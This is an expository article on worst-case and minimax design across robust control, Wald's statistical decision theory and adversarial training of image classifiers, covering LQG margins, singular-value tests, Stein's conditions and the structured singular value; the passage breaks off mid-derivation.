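# Structured versus unstructured uncertainty, minimax regret, and the conservatism of worst-case design

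## Background: designing for the worst case in control, statistics and machine learning

Worst-case design is a method for choosing among options when conditions are uncertain. The designer specifies which conditions might arise, finds each option's worst result under those conditions, and chooses the option whose worst result is least bad. Control engineers use the method for autopilots and other controllers that have to keep working when the machine differs from its mathematical model. Statisticians have used it to choose decision rules when they have no probabilities to rely on. In machine learning, it underlies adversarial training, which makes image classifiers harder to fool with image changes that a person would hardly notice.

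Engineers call a design conservative when it gives up performance to guard against conditions that never occur. How conservative a design is depends on the uncertainty set, which is the collection of conditions it must withstand, and on the quantity whose worst value the designer tries to keep small.

### Feedback loops and imperfect models

A control system steers a physical system, called the plant, such as an aircraft, a chemical reactor or a submarine. Sensors measure what the plant is doing. The difference between the measured and desired values is the error signal, which the controller, today usually a program, converts into commands for the plant's actuators. When an aircraft flies 50 metres too low, the autopilot raises the elevators, the aircraft climbs, the altimeter gives a new reading and the autopilot adjusts again. Each command affects the next measurement, which determines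 the next command, so the system forms a loop.

One of the main reasons engineers measure a plant's output, instead of computing every command in advance from a model, is that the model is wrong. In *Robustness Results in LQG Based Multivariable Control Designs*, Lehtomaki, Sandell and Athans (1980) call any model at best an approximation, and the simple linear models mostly used for design rather crude ones. These linear models hold only over some range of inputs, which the people who supply them rarely state. The paper also quotes the military specification for flight control systems, which lists data errors, manufacturing tolerances, ageing, wear and bad calibration during maintenance as further sources of error. The difference between the modelled plant and the real one is called the perturbation, which control engineers write as Δ.

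Feedback corrects for much of this, but the feedback loop can also become unstable. Let $x$ be the deviation from the wanted value and $u$ the command, and suppose the deviation changes at the rate $\dot x = x + bu$, where $b$ is the strength of the actuator. Without a command, the deviation grows. If the model has $b = 1$, the controller $u = -2x$ gives $\dot x = -x$, and the deviation dies away. If the real actuator has only 40% of its modelled strength, the same controller gives $\dot x = 0.2x$, and the loop is unstable, meaning that the deviation grows exponentially until something saturates or breaks. In loops with delays, too much actuator strength can also cause instability.

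Engineers express the distance to instability as a margin. The gain margin is the factor by which the loop's strength can change before the loop becomes unstable. The phase margin is the corresponding allowance for timing, given as the angle by which a sinusoidal signal can shift as it travels around the loop. In the example, the loop stays stable as long as $b$ exceeds one half, so the actuator can lose just under half its strength or gain any amount.

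### Optimal control without guaranteed margins

From around 1960 control theorists worked on computing the best controller directly. The engineer specifies a linear model, a quadratic cost that penalises deviations and control effort, and Gaussian noise, and standard formulas return the controller with the lowest average cost. Bernhardsson and Åström's *Control System Design* attributes the method's popularity to its being automatic, handling many inputs and outputs, needing only reasonable computation, and suiting space and aircraft work, where good models often existed. If the controller can measure every variable in the model, the design (a linear-quadratic or LQ regulator) also has guaranteed margins. The system stays stable if the gain falls to one half or rises without limit, as in the example above, or if the phase shifts by up to 60 degrees.

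Real sensors seldom measure every variable. A Kalman filter, an algorithm that runs a copy of the model alongside the plant and corrects it with each measurement, estimates the missing ones, and the combination of filter and regulator is the linear-quadratic-Gaussian or LQG controller. Did the margins survive the addition of the filter? John Doyle, then working for Honeywell, answered in a note whose abstract reads, in full, "There are none." The argument in Doyle (1978), in *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators*, is a single counterexample with two state variables, one input and one measurement. Let the real actuator be $m$ times as strong as the filter's copy of the model has it. Stability then requires

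$$m < 1 + \frac{1}{df}, \qquad f = 2+\sqrt{4+q}, \quad d = 2+\sqrt{4+\sigma},$$

where $q$ is the weight on deviations in the cost and $\sigma$ the intensity of the noise acting on the plant. With $q = \sigma = 1$ the loop fails once the actuator is about 5.6% stronger than modelled. With both at 10,000 it fails at a hundredth of one per cent. Engineers of the time often raised exactly these two numbers as a rough way to improve a controller's sensitivity. Doyle did not claim that every LQG controller is fragile. His conclusion was that the method gives no general assurance, so that designers must test the margins of each design.

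Practitioners had already met the problem. Safonov and Fan (1997), in *Editorial*, date the theory's crisis to 1975 and recall a classified study in which an LQG controller made a simulated Trident submarine surface unexpectedly in moderately rough seas. Doyle (1996), in *Robust and optimal control*, dismissed the guarantee for LQ regulators as having no practical value. The 1980 analysis by Lehtomaki and colleagues gives a good reason to agree. The full 60 degrees of phase margin require a loop whose response falls off at high frequency as one over the frequency, but physical systems fall off at least as fast as one over its square.

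### Eigenvalues, norms and singular values

Margins for a single loop miss another kind of fragility. The military specification told engineers to test systems with several loops by varying one loop and holding the others at their nominal values. But when an aircraft changes speed or altitude, the pressure of the oncoming air alters the effect of all its control surfaces at once. Lehtomaki and colleagues show what such a test can overlook with a system of two variables, whose deviations under feedback obey

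$$\dot x = Ax, \qquad A = \begin{pmatrix} -2 & -b \\ 0 & -2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Here $b$ measures how strongly the second command affects the first variable. An eigenvalue of $A$ is a number $\lambda$ for which some nonzero vector $v$ satisfies $Av = \lambda v$. Along that vector the system behaves like the single equation $\dot x = \lambda x$, so the loop is stable when every eigenvalue has a negative real part. Both eigenvalues of $A$ are −2, whatever the value of $b$. The standard stability diagram does not depend on $b$ either, and the usual reading of it gives an unlimited upward gain margin and a phase margin of 106 degrees.

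Now let $b$ be 100, and let the real plant have a slight spill-over $\varepsilon$ in the other direction, so that the zero in the corner of $A$ becomes $-\varepsilon$. The eigenvalues become $-2 \pm \sqrt{100\varepsilon}$. At $\varepsilon = 0.04$ one of them reaches zero. At $\varepsilon = 0.05$ it is about +0.24, so an error of 0.05 in one entry makes the deviation grow in a loop that looked very safe.

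A measure of size shows the danger that cannot be seen from the eigenvalues. A norm assigns a length to a vector. The most common family is the $L_p$ norms, defined by $\|v\|_p = (\sum_i |v_i|^p)^{1/p}$. The $L_2$ norm is ordinary length, and the $L_\infty$ norm, the limit as $p$ grows, is the largest absolute entry. For the vector (3, 4), the $L_2$ norm is 5 and the $L_\infty$ norm is 4. In the plane, the vectors of $L_2$ norm at most $\varepsilon$ fill a disc and those of $L_\infty$ norm at most $\varepsilon$ fill a square.

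For a matrix, the largest singular value is the greatest factor by which it can stretch a vector:

$$\bar\sigma(A) = \max_{v \neq 0} \frac{\|Av\|_2}{\|v\|_2}.$$

With $b = 100$ the largest singular value is 100.04, while the spectral radius, the largest absolute eigenvalue, is only 2. The smallest singular value is the least factor by which $A$ stretches a vector. It also equals the size, measured by the largest singular value, of the smallest matrix that gives $A$ an eigenvalue of zero when added to it. For this $A$ it is 0.04, the size of the perturbation that brought the loop to the edge of instability. Instability can also begin as a growing oscillation, so Lehtomaki and colleagues compute the corresponding number at every frequency. The lowest value bounds the changes that all the loops can tolerate together.

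According to Safonov and Fan, consultants at Honeywell, including Doyle and Safonov, adopted singular values for this purpose in 1978. The accompanying description of model error is simple. It puts every difference between model and plant into one matrix Δ and requires only that the largest singular value of Δ stay below a bound. A controller is acceptable if the loop remains stable for every such Δ. Doyle (1985), in *Structured Uncertainty in Control System Design*, distinguishes these perturbations from uncertain inputs such as gusts and sensor noise. A gust disturbs a stable linear loop temporarily, whereas a change in the plant can make the loop unstable.

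Engineers nevertheless came to treat noise and plant error by the same worst-case method, partly for convenience. Noise does not shift to the frequency at which a loop is most sensitive, and Doyle later wrote that modelling it as if it did would seem misguided if this did not allow a common treatment of both. In his 1996 retrospective he wrote, "We compromised on performance to get one norm that let us do everything."

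### Wald's minimax criterion

Statistics had a general theory of worst-case choice well before this. Abraham Wald, a statistician at Columbia University, outlined it in 1939 and developed it fully in *Statistical Decision Functions* (Wald, 1950). In his theory, the experimenter knows only that the probability distribution behind the data belongs to a given class. A decision function specifies which observations to make and what to decide after each possible result. Its risk under a particular distribution is the expected loss, including the cost of the observations. Under the minimax criterion, the experimenter chooses the decision function whose largest risk over the class is smallest.

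One of Wald's illustrations is a lot of manufactured goods that an inspector must accept or reject. Leave out the sampling, allow only two states, and invent some losses:

| | Lot is good | Lot is bad | Worst loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Reject | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The minimax choice is to reject, even if only one lot in a thousand is bad, because the calculation uses no probabilities. Wald proved that, under fairly weak conditions, a minimax solution is also the best choice for someone who holds the least favourable probabilities. In the table, rejecting minimises the expected loss only if the inspector puts the chance of a bad lot at five in six or higher.

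Wald defended the criterion modestly, as reasonable in general when the experimenter has no prior probabilities. He also read the decision problem as a zero-sum game against Nature. He admitted that we can hardly suppose Nature wants to maximise the loss, but thought it "perhaps not unreasonable" to behave as if it did, because Nature's choice is unknown. The admission matters more for metal fatigue in an aircraft, which involves no opponent, than for image filtering, where a person may deliberately tamper with an image to get it past the filter.

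### Adversarial training and the common formula

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, carried the idea into deep learning and traced their formula back to Wald. A classifier has parameters $\theta$, and a loss $L(\theta, x, y)$ measures how badly it does on an input $x$ with the correct label $y$. Ordinary training minimises the average loss. Adversarial training first allows an attacker to add a perturbation $\delta$ from a permitted set $S$ to each input:

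$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big].$$

The set $S$ specifies the threat model, meaning the changes the attacker can make. Mądry and colleagues used the $L_\infty$ ball, which lets the attacker alter every pixel by up to a fixed amount $\varepsilon$. They meant it to capture images that look alike, but they also called for richer notions of similarity. Researchers still dispute how well the ball describes real changes.

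Training alternates between attacking an image and updating the model. The attack, projected gradient descent, starts at a random point in the ball. In each round, it computes how the loss responds to each pixel, shifts every pixel by a small step in the direction that raises the loss, and pulls back any pixel that has left the permitted range. After several rounds, the training algorithm updates $\theta$ on the altered image as if it were an ordinary example.

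There is only experimental evidence, not a proof, that the attack finds the true maximum. For individual test images, Mądry and colleagues restarted the attack from 100,000 random points and found that it ended at nearly the same loss each time, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured that no other attack using only gradients would do much better, but conceded that isolated points with higher loss might exist. Against the strongest attacks in their tests, their best network for handwritten digits classified more than 89% of images correctly, and their network for small colour photographs classified 46% correctly. A low adversarial loss guarantees robustness only to perturbations inside $S$, and only if the attack came close to the maximum.

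The worst case sits inside an average here, since the attacker adapts to each image while the images themselves come from an ordinary distribution. An attacker who picks a perturbation for each image has in effect picked one long list of perturbations, however, so all three problems fit one formula:

$$\min_{d \in D}\; \max_{s \in S}\; J(d, s).$$

| Field | Design $d$ | Member $s$ of the set | Quantity $J$ |
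|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Controller | Perturbation Δ of the plant, with its largest singular value under a bound | Gain from disturbances to error, infinite if the loop is unstable |
| Statistics | Decision function | Probability distribution behind the data | Risk |
| Adversarial training | Parameters $\theta$ | One $\delta$ from the ball for each example | Average loss |

Someone who finds the resulting design too cautious but wants to keep the minimax form can change the set $S$ or the quantity $J$. Charles Manski's *Statistical Decision Theory for Treatment Choice* divides Wald's procedure into three steps: specify the states that the decision maker thinks possible, discard any rule if another does at least as well in every state and better in at least one, and apply a criterion to the rules that remain. Changing $S$ alters the first step, and changing $J$ alters the last.

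Control engineers shrank the set of perturbations by excluding those whose form the physical system rules out, and Doyle developed the structured singular value as a measure for this smaller set. The statistician Leonard Savage instead replaced loss with regret, which is the loss minus the smallest loss that any option would have given in the same state. Either change can reverse the inspector's decision. If the factory's records rule out a bad lot, only the first column of the table applies, and accepting gives a loss of 0 while rejecting gives a loss of 5. If both columns apply and the inspector minimises the worst regret, accepting is again better, with a worst regret of 1 against 5 for rejecting.

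## Unstructured uncertainty and the three ways a design can be too cautious

The inspector's minimax choice was correct for the states in the table, and it changed only when a column was removed. The control test for unstructured uncertainty is also exact for the set of cases it considers. A loop passes if and only if it stays stable under every perturbation up to a given size, with no hidden safety factor. But a loop that no real error could destabilize may still fail, because the set can include perturbations that never occur.

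### An exact test for one perturbation

To apply the test, engineers redraw the loop as two boxes that feed signals to each other. One holds the perturbation Δ, and the other, $M$, holds everything else: the modelled plant, the controller and the connections between them. Doyle observed in 1985 that any linear system with uncertain parts can be redrawn this way, and that the size limit on Δ can always be 1, because the engineer can build any other limit into $M$. For instance, model error usually grows with frequency, so $M$ would contain a weight that also grows with frequency.

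A linear system turns a sine wave into another sine wave of the same frequency, rescaled and shifted in time. At each frequency $\omega$ the box $M$ therefore amounts to a matrix of complex numbers, $M(j\omega)$, whose entries give the rescaling and the shift from each input to each output. The test uses the peak of this matrix's largest singular value over all frequencies, which engineers write as $\|M\|_\infty$. Provided that $M$ is stable by itself, Doyle's Theorem RSU (robust stability, unstructured) reads

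$$\text{the loop is stable for every } \Delta \text{ with } \bar\sigma(\Delta) < 1 \iff \|M\|_\infty \le 1.$$

Doyle credited the theorem to earlier work and called it simple. Its core needs only constant matrices, since $M$ and Δ are constant matrices at any single frequency. Let $u$ be the signal leaving $M$ and $v$ the signal leaving Δ, so that $u = Mv$ and $v = \Delta u$, and therefore $u = M\Delta u$. Packard and Doyle (1993), in *The Complex Structured Singular Value*, call such a loop stable if $u = v = 0$ is the only solution. If there is another solution, any multiple of it is also a solution, so signals of any size can circulate without any input.

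Suppose first that $\bar\sigma(\Delta) < 1/\bar\sigma(M)$. Then for every nonzero $u$

$$\|M\Delta u\| \le \bar\sigma(M)\,\bar\sigma(\Delta)\,\|u\| < \|u\|,$$

so $M\Delta u$ cannot equal $u$, and the loop is stable. Now look for a perturbation that does cause trouble. Take the unit vector $v_0$ that $M$ stretches most, and write $Mv_0 = \bar\sigma(M)\,u_0$, where $u_0$ also has length one. Set

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{\bar\sigma(M)}\, v_0 u_0^{*},$$

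where $u_0^{*}$ is the conjugate transpose of $u_0$. The size of this Δ is exactly $1/\bar\sigma(M)$, and $M\Delta u_0 = Mv_0/\bar\sigma(M) = u_0$. The signal $u_0$ comes back unchanged after a trip around the loop, and the loop is unstable. The smallest destabilising matrix therefore has size $1/\bar\sigma(M)$, neither more nor less.

A real loop responds differently at different frequencies, so the construction starts at the frequency where $\bar\sigma(M(j\omega))$ peaks. It yields a matrix of complex numbers. Standard software then finds a stable physical system that has this response at that frequency and whose gain is no larger at any other. NASA's workshop lecture *Robust Stability With Unstructured Uncertainty* (2025) adds that engineers can put the destabilising error into a nonlinear simulation to see what it does there.

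A failed test comes with a specific perturbation that makes the loop unstable. Because that perturbation is in the uncertainty set, a sharper mathematical test would fail too. Doyle attributed the weakness to the assumption that only the size of Δ is known. Practical problems, he wrote, generally involve several separate errors: uncertain real-valued coefficients in the equations of motion, and unmodelled dynamics in various parts of the plant. A single matrix with one size limit rarely describes them adequately.

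### Two tolerances for one loop

How much can the description matter? Consider the matrix

$$T = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 250 \\ 0 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix},$$

which has the eigenvalues and the largest singular value of an example that Recht (2026), in *Structured Uncertainties*, discussed with a graduate class. It takes the place of $M$ for a loop with two channels whose plant is off by a factor $I + \Delta$. (The sign in front of $T$ does not matter, since the set contains $-\Delta$ along with Δ.)

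Suppose that each channel has its own error and neither error spills into the other channel. Then Δ is diagonal, with entries $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$, and

$$\det(I - T\Delta) = (1 - 0.5\,\delta_1)(1 - 0.5\,\delta_2).$$

The loop becomes unstable only when one of the errors reaches size 2, and the 250 no longer affects the result. An error of 2 is very large, because in an ordinary negative-feedback loop the harmful value is −2, which turns an actuator's full push into an equally strong pull. Recht gets the same figure for the narrower case in which both channels share one error, where the tolerance is one over the spectral radius.

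Now let Δ be any matrix. The largest singular value of $T$ is about 250, so by the theorem the tolerance is about 0.004. The tolerance is this small because of a possible spill-over between channels, as in the system that Lehtomaki and colleagues analysed. If every entry of Δ is zero except the lower left one, $c$, the determinant becomes $1 - 250c$, which is zero at $c = 0.004$. A signal in the second channel arrives in the first 250 times larger. The error then sends 0.004 of it back to the second, along a path that doesn't exist without the error, and the signal returns to its original size.

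The two tolerances differ by a factor of 500, and the factor can be arbitrarily large. If both 1/2 entries in $T$ are replaced with 0, the determinant for independent errors is always 1, so no such error destabilises the loop, however large it is. The tolerance for arbitrary matrices is still 0.004, and it shrinks if the 250 grows. Doyle had this kind of case in mind when he warned that the unstructured test can be arbitrarily conservative when applied to errors with a known form.

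A second workshop lecture, NASA's *Robustness Analysis Examples Using the Structured Singular Value (𝜇)* (2025), finds the same pattern in a loop with dynamics. The plant has two commands and two outputs. Each command moves its own output, and the second command also moves the first output, ten times as strongly. When the channels are tested one at a time, the loop tolerates any decrease or increase in either channel's gain, or a phase shift of 90 degrees. When both channels have independent gain and phase errors, the margin is 1.996, compared with 2 for one channel at a time. Against an arbitrary matrix error, the margin is 0.196. This last margin is on a scale that measures errors slightly differently, but that does not explain a gap of this size.

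The arithmetic for this plant is short enough to check by hand. Let the error send 20% of the first command, with its sign reversed, into the second actuator. The deviations then obey

$$\dot x_1 = x_1 - 10x_2, \qquad \dot x_2 = 0.2x_1 - x_2,$$

whose eigenvalues are $\pm j$. The loop oscillates for ever. A constant leak of 20% does nearly as much harm as the worst error in the set.

Whether such a leak can occur depends on the hardware and cannot be determined by any calculation on $M$. Two motors on separate shafts, each with its own amplifier, may both be weaker than their data sheets specify, but the first amplifier cannot turn the second shaft. If the two motors share a power supply or a flexible mounting, a leak is quite possible, and 0.196 is the right number to use. The NASA lecture leaves this judgement to the engineer.

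An engineer can also assume too little interaction. Lecture slides from LSU compare two simple tests. The norm of the whole matrix is conservative because it ignores the structure of the errors, while a one-at-a-time check like that of the military specification is optimistic because it ignores how the errors interact. In the examples so far, the one-at-a-time check caused no trouble when the errors were independent, but it fails even for independent errors if every entry of the matrix is 0.5. A single error must then reach 2 to cause instability, but two errors of size 1 can cause it together, since the determinant is $1 - 0.5(\delta_1 + \delta_2)$. The largest singular value of this matrix is also 1, so here the unstructured test gives the right answer even for independent errors.

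| Matrix | One channel in error | Independent errors in both | Any matrix error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rows (0.5, 250) and (0, 0.5) | 2 | 2 | 0.004 |
| Rows (0, 250) and (0, 0) | No limit | No limit | 0.004 |
| Rows (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.5) | 2 | 1 | 1 |

Each entry is the smallest perturbation size at which the loop becomes unstable. Ignoring structure makes this size far too small in every row except the last, where it makes no difference, so an engineer cannot correct the unstructured answer by a standard factor.

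### Stein's round specifications

A loop must be stable and also keep its errors small. In *Beyond Singular Values and Loop Shapes*, Stein (1985) described a difficulty in meeting the second requirement with tests based on singular values, which he and Doyle had helped to develop. The difficulty depends on whether the specifications are, in his phrase, spatially round. A set of errors or commands is round if it extends equally far in every spatial direction, meaning every combination of channels, such as "more of the first output and less of the second".

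In Stein's starting case, commands may have any direction, with a strength $w_r$ that depends only on frequency, and the plant error $L$ may be any matrix of size up to $w_L$, which is also a function of frequency. The sensitivity $S$ maps commands to tracking errors, and the complementary sensitivity is $T = I - S$. The loop stays stable for every such $L$ exactly when $\bar\sigma(w_L T) < 1$ at every frequency. With no plant error, performance would require $\bar\sigma(w_r S) < \tau$, where $\tau$ is the largest acceptable tracking error.

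A plant error changes the sensitivity from $S$ to $S(I + LT)^{-1}$. The additional factor can magnify the tracking error by at most $1/(1 - \bar\sigma(w_L T))$, so the loop performs well for the whole set if

$$\bar\sigma(w_r S) < \tau\,\big[1 - \bar\sigma(w_L T)\big].$$

This condition is sufficient. Stein derived a necessary one by replacing the largest singular value of $w_L T$ with the smallest. The true requirement lies between the two, which are close when $T$ has nearly the same gain in all directions.

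Even when the necessary and sufficient conditions do not coincide, the gap between them is tolerable. Designers typically keep $\bar\sigma(w_L T)$ at 0.5 or less to leave some margin, so the bracket in the sufficient condition is at least 0.5. The bracket in the necessary condition cannot exceed 1, so the sufficient condition overstates the need by less than a factor of two. If $\bar\sigma(w_L T)$ is instead 0.9, the bracket in the sufficient condition falls to 0.1 and the bound on the overstatement rises to a factor of ten.

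Specifications that are not round remove even this protection. Let the commands and the plant errors each have their own directional shape, described by a weighting matrix instead of a single number. Stein showed that the tightest sufficient condition obtainable from singular values then has a further divisor,

$$\bar\sigma(W_e S W_r) < \tau\,\frac{1 - \bar\sigma(W_i T W_o)}{\kappa}, \qquad \kappa = \frac{\bar\sigma(W_o^{-1}W_r)}{\underline\sigma(W_o^{-1}W_r)},$$

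where $W_e$ shapes the tracking errors that count, $W_r$ shapes the commands, $W_i$ and $W_o$ shape the input and output of the plant error, and $\underline\sigma$ is the smallest singular value. The number $\kappa$, a condition number, measures how badly the directional shape of the commands matches that of the plant errors. It is 1 when the shapes agree. With $\kappa = 100$ and a bracket of 0.5, the nominal loop would have to keep its errors 200 times below the target. Often it cannot. Since $S + T = I$, pushing $S$ towards zero pushes $T$ towards the identity, and stability requires $T$ to be small wherever the plant error is large. Stein noted that designers often find the condition impossibly tight for this reason.

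Specifications lose their roundness in ordinary ways. Suppose the actuators introduce an error $L$ at the plant's input, and the set of possible errors is round there. The real plant is $G(I + L) = (I + GLG^{-1})G$, so the same error seen at the output is $GLG^{-1}$. Take a plant that multiplies its first input by 100 and its second by 1, and let the errors in $L$ be at most 0.1. An error of 0.1 in the upper right corner of $L$ becomes 10 at the output, and an error of 0.1 in the lower left corner becomes 0.001. A round set at the output that covers the first must also include lower left errors ten thousand times larger than any that can occur. Disturbances that enter at the input cause the same problem, and both affect plants with very unequal gains in different directions, such as distillation columns.

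Stein's weighting matrices describe these lopsided sets accurately, but his last condition is still too cautious because its derivation bounds a product of matrices by the product of their separate worst cases, and there may be no single perturbation that attains all of them. His remedy was an exact condition in terms of the structured singular value μ, which is one over the size of the smallest destabilising perturbation of the permitted form.

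### A large set, a loose test and the criterion itself

An engineer who calls a design conservative may be objecting to the set of perturbations, the test, or the decision to judge by the worst case at all, and each problem has a different fix.

A mass on a spring shows what an oversized set can cost. Let the equation of motion be

$$\ddot x + 0.02\,\dot x + (1 + \delta)\,x = 0,$$

so that the damping is 1% of the value that would just prevent oscillation, and let $\delta$ be the error in the modelled stiffness. If $\delta$ is a constant, the motion dies away for every $\delta$ above −1. The spring can lose almost all its stiffness, or become a thousand times stiffer, without any loss of stability. The unstructured test treats $\delta$ as an unknown dynamic system of limited gain. The matching $M$ is a single number at each frequency, it peaks at 50 near the resonance, and the test certifies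 errors only up to 2%. The error that breaks the loop at 2% is a spring whose force lags a quarter of a cycle behind the displacement, which cancels the damping and keeps the mass swinging. Steel springs do not behave like this, but the set includes one that does. Dahleh, Dahleh and Verghese, in *Robust Performance and Introduction to the Structured Singular Value Function*, a chapter of lecture notes from MIT, make the general point: an engineer can always treat an unknown constant as an unknown dynamic system, and gets conservative conditions by doing so. The cure is to put what is known about the hardware into the set.

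Loose tests can be costly even when the set is right. Dahleh and colleagues work through a loop with one command and one output that must reject disturbances despite an error in the plant. They turn the performance target into a second, fictitious perturbation, which runs from the tracking error back to the disturbance, so that Δ has two separate entries on its diagonal. At each frequency the exact condition is

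$$|W_1 T| + |W_2 S| \le 1,$$

where $W_1$ is the size of the plant error and $W_2$ the strictness of the performance target. The generic test $\bar\sigma(M) \le 1$ guarantees the same thing, but Dahleh and colleagues call it "far from necessary", because it ignores the diagonal form of Δ.

Some numbers make the difference plain. Let $W_1 = W_2 = 0.5$, and let the plant respond to one unit of command by moving 100 centimetres, with a controller that returns 0.01 units of command per centimetre. Then $S = T = 0.5$, and the left side of the exact condition is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5, which leaves a factor of two to spare. The generic test uses the matrix

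$$M = \begin{pmatrix} -0.25 & -0.0025 \\ 25 & 0.25 \end{pmatrix},$$

whose largest singular value is about 25, so the loop fails by a wide margin. Now record the output in metres. The loop is physically the same and the exact sum is still 0.5, but every entry of $M$ becomes 0.25 in size and the largest singular value falls to 0.5. The loop had failed because of the choice of centimetres. The scaled test that Doyle recommended searches over all such changes of units for the most favourable one, and for this problem it gives the exact answer.

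A loose test and an oversized set are harder to tell apart than the two examples suggest. The test $\bar\sigma(M) \le 1$ is loose if Δ has two separate entries, but it is exact if Δ may be any matrix, so an engineer who uses it has in effect chosen the larger set. In the Stanford lecture *Summary and conclusions*, Lall (2001) notes that for errors in more than three separate parts of a plant, the scaled test can overstate the danger if the errors' behaviour does not change over time. The test is exact if the errors may be arbitrary operators, whose behaviour can change over time. The same result can therefore be too cautious for a mismeasured spring but correct for a part that changes while the machine runs. Lall also notes that finding the exact answer for fixed errors is NP-hard in general, which means that computer scientists know no method that solves every large instance in a reasonable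 time, and expect none.

Choosing a controller by its worst case can be too cautious even when the uncertainty set is right and the test is accurate. The NASA lecture on the structured singular value analyses a loop with two inputs and two outputs, in which a physical parameter may vary by 10% and each actuator has unmodelled dynamics. For the nominal plant, tracking errors are at most 1.13 times the size of the commands. For the worst plant in the set, the figure is between 2.160 and 2.164, so the test is accurate to about 0.2%. A hypothetical rival controller might have a figure of 2.1 for every plant in the set, including the nominal one. The minimax criterion would select the rival, although its figure is nearly twice as high for the nominal plant, which the engineer considers most likely.

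Giving up performance for robustness is sometimes justified. The same lecture compares two controllers for a plant with a weakly damped resonance at 13 radians per second, where both the frequency and the damping may be off by 20%. One controller reduces its commands at all high frequencies. The other has a filter tuned to block the resonance, and its loop runs about twice as fast. The slower loop stays stable for parameter errors of up to about 63%. The faster one becomes unstable when the resonance is 3.7% below its expected value, even though it has a larger phase margin (65 degrees against 55). A worst-case designer chooses the slower controller, which is easy to justify for an aircraft because an unstable loop can destroy it. The designer would make the same choice even if 999 plants in every thousand were within 3% of the expected frequency and the controller could switch itself off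 safely in the other one.

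## Structured uncertainty and the structured singular value

Two motors on separate shafts cannot leak commands into each other, and a stability test should take this into account. Doyle, Wall and Stein (1982) introduced a matrix function for this purpose in *Performance and robustness analysis for structured uncertainty*. They named it the structured singular value, written μ, and described it as a "nonconservative measure of performance". This is accurate for a set of fixed linear errors, because μ is defined by the smallest error of the permitted form that makes the loop unstable. In practice, though, software can often compute only upper and lower bounds on μ, and μ is still a worst-case measure.

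### Collecting scattered errors into one matrix

Before computing μ, an engineer has to gather all the unknown parts of a system into one matrix. Packard and Doyle illustrate the procedure with a mass on a spring with a damper, whose position $x$ obeys

$$m\ddot x + c\dot x + kx = F,$$

where $F$ is the applied force. Suppose the data sheets give the mass, damping and stiffness only to within some percentage. Write

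$$m = \bar m(1 + w_m\delta_m), \qquad c = \bar c(1 + w_c\delta_c), \qquad k = \bar k(1 + w_k\delta_k).$$

The barred values are nominal, the weights $w$ are known (0.1 for a tolerance of 10%), and the three numbers $\delta$ are unknown but at most 1 in size. Substituting these and moving the unknown terms to the right gives

$$\bar m\ddot x + \bar c\dot x + \bar k x = F - w_m\bar m\,v_1 - w_c\bar c\,v_2 - w_k\bar k\,v_3,$$

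$$\begin{pmatrix} v_1 \\ v_2 \\ v_3 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} \delta_m & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & \delta_c & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & \delta_k \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} \ddot x \\ \dot x \\ x \end{pmatrix}.$$

The first equation contains only known constants and becomes the box $M$ of the unstructured test. The diagonal matrix is Δ, and its off-diagonal entries are zero for physical reasons. For example, an error in the stiffness produces a force proportional to the position, never to the velocity.

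The same procedure works for an aircraft or a chemical plant, one component at a time. The engineer cuts each component's model where signals enter and leave its unknown part, labels those signals, and redraws the diagram with everything known in $M$ and the unknown parts along the diagonal of Δ. This always succeeds for linear components, because connecting several descriptions of this form gives another of the same form. Packard and Doyle note that structure arises even when the engineer knows nothing about the form of each component's error. Such an error receives signals only from its own component, so it occupies one block of Δ, and the other entries in that block's rows and columns are zero.

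Blocks come in two kinds. A full block is a matrix limited only in size, and it suits unmodelled dynamics that several signals can excite, such as the bending of a wing. A repeated scalar block is a single unknown number multiplied by an identity matrix. It suits a parameter that enters the equations in several places, as air density does for an aircraft. With $S$ repeated scalars and $F$ full blocks, the permitted set is

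$$\mathbf{\Delta} = \big\{\mathrm{diag}(\delta_1 I, \dots, \delta_S I, \Delta_1, \dots, \Delta_F)\big\}.$$

The entries are complex numbers in the standard theory, as in the unstructured test.

### The definition of μ and its two extremes

Let $M$ be the matrix of the known part at one frequency. The structured singular value is

$$\mu_{\mathbf{\Delta}}(M) = \frac{1}{\min\{\bar\sigma(\Delta) : \Delta \in \mathbf{\Delta},\ \det(I - M\Delta) = 0\}},$$

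and it is zero if no permitted Δ makes the determinant vanish. As before, a zero determinant means an unstable loop, so $1/\mu$ is the size of the smallest permitted error that destabilises it.

The spring is simple enough to work out by hand. Set $F = 0$, consider motion at frequency $\omega$, and let $P = \bar k - \bar m\omega^2 + j\omega\bar c$. Then

$$\det(I - M\Delta) = 1 + \frac{-\omega^2 w_m\bar m\,\delta_m + j\omega w_c\bar c\,\delta_c + w_k\bar k\,\delta_k}{P}.$$

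If the three errors may be complex, each can take the phase that makes the terms add up in the harmful direction. The smallest size that suffices is therefore $|P|$ divided by the sum of the terms' sizes, and

$$\mu = \frac{w_m\bar m\,\omega^2 + w_c\bar c\,\omega + w_k\bar k}{|P|}.$$

Suppose the mass and stiffness are both 1 with 10% tolerances, and the damping is 0.02 with a 50% tolerance. Near the resonance at $\omega = 1$, the formula gives 0.21/0.02, or 10.5. The loop then tolerates errors only up to about a tenth of the stated tolerances, or roughly 1% in mass and stiffness. Physical springs tolerate much larger errors because their parameter errors are real numbers, not complex ones.

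For two extreme structures μ is a familiar quantity. Suppose that Δ consists of one repeated scalar, $\Delta = \delta I$. The determinant of $I - \delta M$ vanishes exactly when $1/\delta$ is an eigenvalue of $M$, so the smallest harmful $\delta$ belongs to the largest eigenvalue, and $\mu$ equals the spectral radius $\rho(M)$. Suppose instead that Δ is one full block. The smallest destabilising matrix then has size $1/\bar\sigma(M)$, by the theorem for unstructured errors, and μ equals the largest singular value. Every other structure contains the matrices $\delta I$ and lies inside the set of all matrices. Enlarging the set can only bring in smaller harmful errors, and therefore

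$$\rho(M) \le \mu_{\mathbf{\Delta}}(M) \le \bar\sigma(M).$$

The two ends can be far apart, with μ at neither. Take the matrix with rows (1, 10) and (−0.1, −1), and let each channel have its own error. Then

$$\det(I - M\Delta) = 1 - \delta_1 + \delta_2,$$

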